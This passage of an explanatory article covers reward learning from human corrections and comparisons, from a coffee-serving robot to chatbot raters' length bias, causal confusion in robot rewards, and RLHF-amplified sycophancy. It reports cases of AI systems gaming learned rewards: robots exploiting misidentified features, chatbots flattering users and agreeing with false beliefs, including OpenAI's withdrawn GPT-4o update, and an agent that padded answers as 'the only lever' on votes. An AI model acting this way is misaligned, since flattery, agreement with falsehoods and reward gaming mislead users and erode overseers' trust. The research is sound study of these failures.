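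Wang's combined method adds up the two kinds of evidence, but a robot could also check whether they disagree. Suppose the coffee robot has learned weights of (0.3, 0.2) from biased pushes and now carries the cup both low and close. If the person keeps intervening when the cup nears their body, the timing suggests that they dislike closeness, although their pushes suggested that they like it. At least one of the two must be misleading, so the robot would have good reason to ask. The robot could only make this check after it had started acting on the mistake, and no experiment has tried it. Wang's models predicted people's goals and interventions but did not control a robot.

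Timing has consistent errors too. As described earlier, people step in sooner, and more often needlessly, when a robot is competent. They also take time to react, which always shifts the correction in the direction of travel. If someone needs half a second to react and the arm moves at 20 cm per second, the cup is 10 cm past the point they objected to by the time they touch it.

The assumption that behaviour gets steadily worse could cause accidental learning by itself. The cup gets lower as it moves from the cabinet to the table. If the person steps in because the cup is still too high, the robot will rank the later, lower positions below the earlier, higher ones, and could conclude that the person dislikes a low cup. Wang's experiments wouldn't have revealed this, because the models used properties of the motion relative to its goal, such as direction and progress, and had no feature like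 height above a table.

Timing can also make a good estimate worse. When Wang and colleagues included corrections from the last tenth of the robot's path, adding timing to the position and direction of the person's first movement made goal inference less accurate.

### The price of another channel

Timing requires no extra effort from the person, but a robot has to make mistakes in front of them to collect it. It is also often unusable because people step in so late. Wang needed enough movement before and after each intervention, and 876 of the 3,585 corrections in the dataset met that requirement.

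A spoken phrase takes a second or two and fits naturally with a push, so it is the most attractive addition for a robot in someone's home. But the phrase has to name the feature clearly, and the person has to know which features the robot can recognize.

Demonstrations and traces take longer. In the study by Merker and colleagues, a demonstration lasted about 16 seconds on average, so three took about 48 seconds. Explanations did not significantly reduce participants' reported workload. Five of the 12 participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance. One of those two said that knowing what confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more" about how to correct it. Ten feature traces would take even more work, and the person would have to provide a new set for every feature they taught.

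The robot may not need to ask often about a lean in the person's pushes. If the lean is stable, the robot could measure it from a few scene edits or clear answers and subtract it from later pushes.

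## Biased judgements in rewards learned from comparisons

In learning from comparisons, the robot shows a person two behaviours and the person picks the better one. The person never touches the arm, so the mechanics of its joints and of their own shoulder can't distort the feedback. But their judgement can still be biased, and the robot will learn that bias too. Most of the evidence on biased judgements comes from language models, because developers commonly train chatbots on comparisons.

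### The comparison model

The usual model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952, makes each behaviour's chance of winning proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(A beats B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Two behaviours with equal rewards each win half the time. A behaviour with one more unit of reward than the other wins 73% of the time.

Let the reward again be a weighted sum of feature counts, theta · Phi. The robot learns from a choice by moving theta in the direction that makes the choice more probable. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula gives

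new theta = old theta + alpha × (1 − P) × (Phi of the chosen path − Phi of the rejected path)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. This is the all-at-once update with one extra factor, 1 − P, which measures how surprising the choice was. Suppose the weights for table and person start at (0, 0), and the person picks the path with a table count 0.3 higher and a person count 0.2 higher. The model gave each path an even chance, so with a learning rate of 1 the weights become (0.15, 0.1). If it had given the chosen path a 90% chance, the step would have been a fifth as long.

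This time the robot produced both paths, so the 0.2 isn't a slip by the person. If the person doesn't care about closeness and the robot shows them enough varied pairs, they will choose the closer path half the time, other things being equal, and the person weight will return to about zero. It may not if the person's judgement is biased or the pairs aren't varied enough.

### Raters who favour length

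To train a chatbot this way, developers have raters compare two answers to the same question. A neural network called a reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and developers then train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

Suppose the developer wants quality, but raters choose as if the reward were quality plus 0.5 times length. Between two equally good answers, they pick one that is a unit longer 62% of the time. The reward model's predictions match their choices when its length weight is 0.5, so that is where learning settles. If every comparison is between two such answers, the typical results are:

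| Comparisons | Learned length weight | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

As with biased pushes, more data only makes the wrong weight more precise. Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons from the same raters wouldn't expose the problem, since those have the same bias.

### Features that happen to go together

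Now suppose the raters care only about quality, but in every pair the better answer is also longer, and the differences in quality and length are equal. The true weights for quality and length are (1, 0). Weights of (0.5, 0.5) or (0, 1) predict the raters' choices just as well, and learning that starts from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5).

The length weight is 0.5 again, but this time the developer can fix it by collecting different pairs. If some pairs contain a short, good answer and a long, poor one, unbiased raters will pick the short one and the length weight will fall to zero. If the raters are biased, the same pairs will still produce a length weight of 0.5.

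*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this second problem in three simulated robot tasks. A program used the true reward to make the comparisons, so they contained no human bias. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons and predicted new ones very well, but robots trained on the learned rewards did badly.

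| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every example. The reward model learned to assign higher rewards to smaller signed distances. The signed distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast-moving arms had slightly higher rewards in the training data, and the robot learned to spin.

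All three learned rewards scored the bad behaviour above the good, so the robots were doing what the rewards favoured. The high accuracy was misleading because the new comparisons came from the same kinds of behaviour as the old ones, while training then led the robots to different kinds. Tien and colleagues also found that random errors in the choices greatly worsened behaviour while accuracy stayed high. Noise is therefore more harmful here than in the simple model with one weight, where it averages out.

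### Adding a reason to each choice

If a rater says why they prefer a behaviour, the reward model may be able to tell which of two correlated features matters. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, convert each behaviour into a list of numbers, phi, and each written reason into another, psi. They then split phi into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

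aligned part = (phi · psi / |psi|²) × psi

Training makes the aligned part predict the choice on its own. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder.

They tested this on a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. They then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still preferred the right behaviour. The table compares the stricter version with a model trained on the same tasks without reasons.

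| Task with colours swapped | Without reasons | With reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking, trained on two tasks | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Placing, trained on two tasks | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Picking, trained on four tasks | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Pulling, trained on four tasks | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Picking from camera images, trained on two tasks | 0.17 | 0.71 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the 0.17 means the model without reasons had mostly learned to prefer red cubes. Extra comparisons helped much less than reasons did. The model without reasons scored 0.69 on picking with 2,000 comparisons per task, while the model with reasons scored 0.73 with 200. Giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was enough to score 0.78.

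The method probably also depended on several tasks. The network that encodes behaviour starts with no link between the word "larger" and size. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the network could satisfy the training objective by encoding redness along the direction for "larger". Training on tasks with opposite colours makes this much harder, because the same reason goes with a red cube in one task and a blue cube in another.

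A program also generated every choice and reason, so the reasons were always true. A human rater who prefers long answers might sincerely write "because it is more accurate". The method would then train the accuracy direction to explain a choice that was based on length. Reasons can help with correlated features but may not help with a bias that raters don't know they have.

### Is a taste for length a bias?

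People tend to vote for longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), visitors compared answers from ten language models that AI agents had trained and a reference model from NVIDIA. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when the lengths were similar and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

These figures overstate the effect of length alone, because longer answers also tend to have more formatting and to come from better models. Huang and colleagues therefore added length, headings, list items and bold text to the comparison model as features. The coefficient for length was 0.17 in the first round of voting, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and 0.39 in the second. At 0.39, an answer whose length advantage over its rival is one standard deviation above average wins about 60% of the time, if everything else is equal.

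Studies of other voters found similar coefficients. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.33 in about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, but only 0.16 for simple factual questions. *SciArena* (2025) reports 0.14 for answers about scientific literature.

These results don't prove that raters are making a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more of what they need. The lower figure for factual questions fits that explanation. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested it more directly by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one trait at a time: padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. On average, the exaggerated traits had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

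The reward model had probably exaggerated patterns in its training data. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted trait, which cut the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement about flattery rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

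A chatbot that pads its answers may therefore have learned to do so more from features that correlate with length than from its raters' judgement. The evidence of a real bias is stronger for citations. Miroyan and colleagues checked about 800 conversations and found that citations irrelevant to the claims they accompanied were associated with more votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Voters don't seem to have checked the sources, though the researchers acknowledge that the finding is only a correlation.

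### Agreeing with false beliefs

Agreement with a user's false belief is easier to classify, because the agreeing answer is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define the raters' bias on a question as the average, over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, of

log [P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

They prove that, with unlimited data and a comparison model that describes the raters correctly, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward exactly when this bias is positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction, because the raters' strong preference against one glaring error outweighs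 their mild preferences for agreement in the other pairs.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, and scored the answers with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. This result measures the reward models rather than the raters, so it could include exaggeration of the kind that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. But Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters prefer answers matching a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

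### How training amplifies a mild preference

Training doesn't make a chatbot reproduce its raters' preferences in the same proportions. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, it changes the probability of each answer to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(strength × reward)

where strength is how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose an agreeing answer and a correcting one start out equally likely, and the agreeing one has 0.5 more reward. That gap corresponds to raters who choose it 62% of the time.

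| Strength | How often the chatbot agrees |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 10 | 99% |

A chatbot that almost never agreed with the false belief before training would change much less, because there would be little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

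The coffee robot also looks for the path with the highest reward, but a wrong weight has a limited effect on that path. The cup can get no closer than the person's body, and the penalty on path length discourages detours. A chatbot can pursue a wrong feature further, because it can keep adding words or agree with everything.

It won't always do so. After the first round of voting, Huang and colleagues gave each AI agent the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged longer answers. The median answer from one model grew from 61 tokens (short pieces of text) to 508, and its rating rose sharply even after the adjustment for length. Its earlier answers may well have been too short. But only five of the ten models gave longer answers by the end, and the best-rated model from the first round was still rated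 best after its median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, a preference for agreement became a problem in ChatGPT when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the product's main models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

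OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery, and notes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

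The checks before release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. If users' ratings favour agreeable answers, a trial that measures whether users like the model will also favour those answers. Checking a person's biased pushes against other evidence with the same bias has the same problem.

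### Fewer ways to limit or undo the error

The one-at-a-time update limits accidental learning by choosing one feature from a list. A neural network that scores text has no such list, but developers can name a few suspect features and correct for them, as Huang and colleagues did with length and formatting. Their correction narrowed the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the ten models from 365 points to 208. But it can't account for a feature nobody thought to include, and it may remove real differences in quality that correlate with length.

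Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction for agreement, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, the right penalty is 0.5, the size of the gap. This is like measuring the lean in someone's pushes and subtracting it. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, because a chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but didn't train a model with it.

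Raters also cannot undo a mistake as they work. Someone who sees the cup drifting toward them can push it away within seconds, but a rater sees only pairs of answers, and the effect of their choices appears after training. By then, the error may have spread to other models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward that unintentionally encouraged its models to mention goblins and other creatures, though human raters were not necessarily the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than the model before it.
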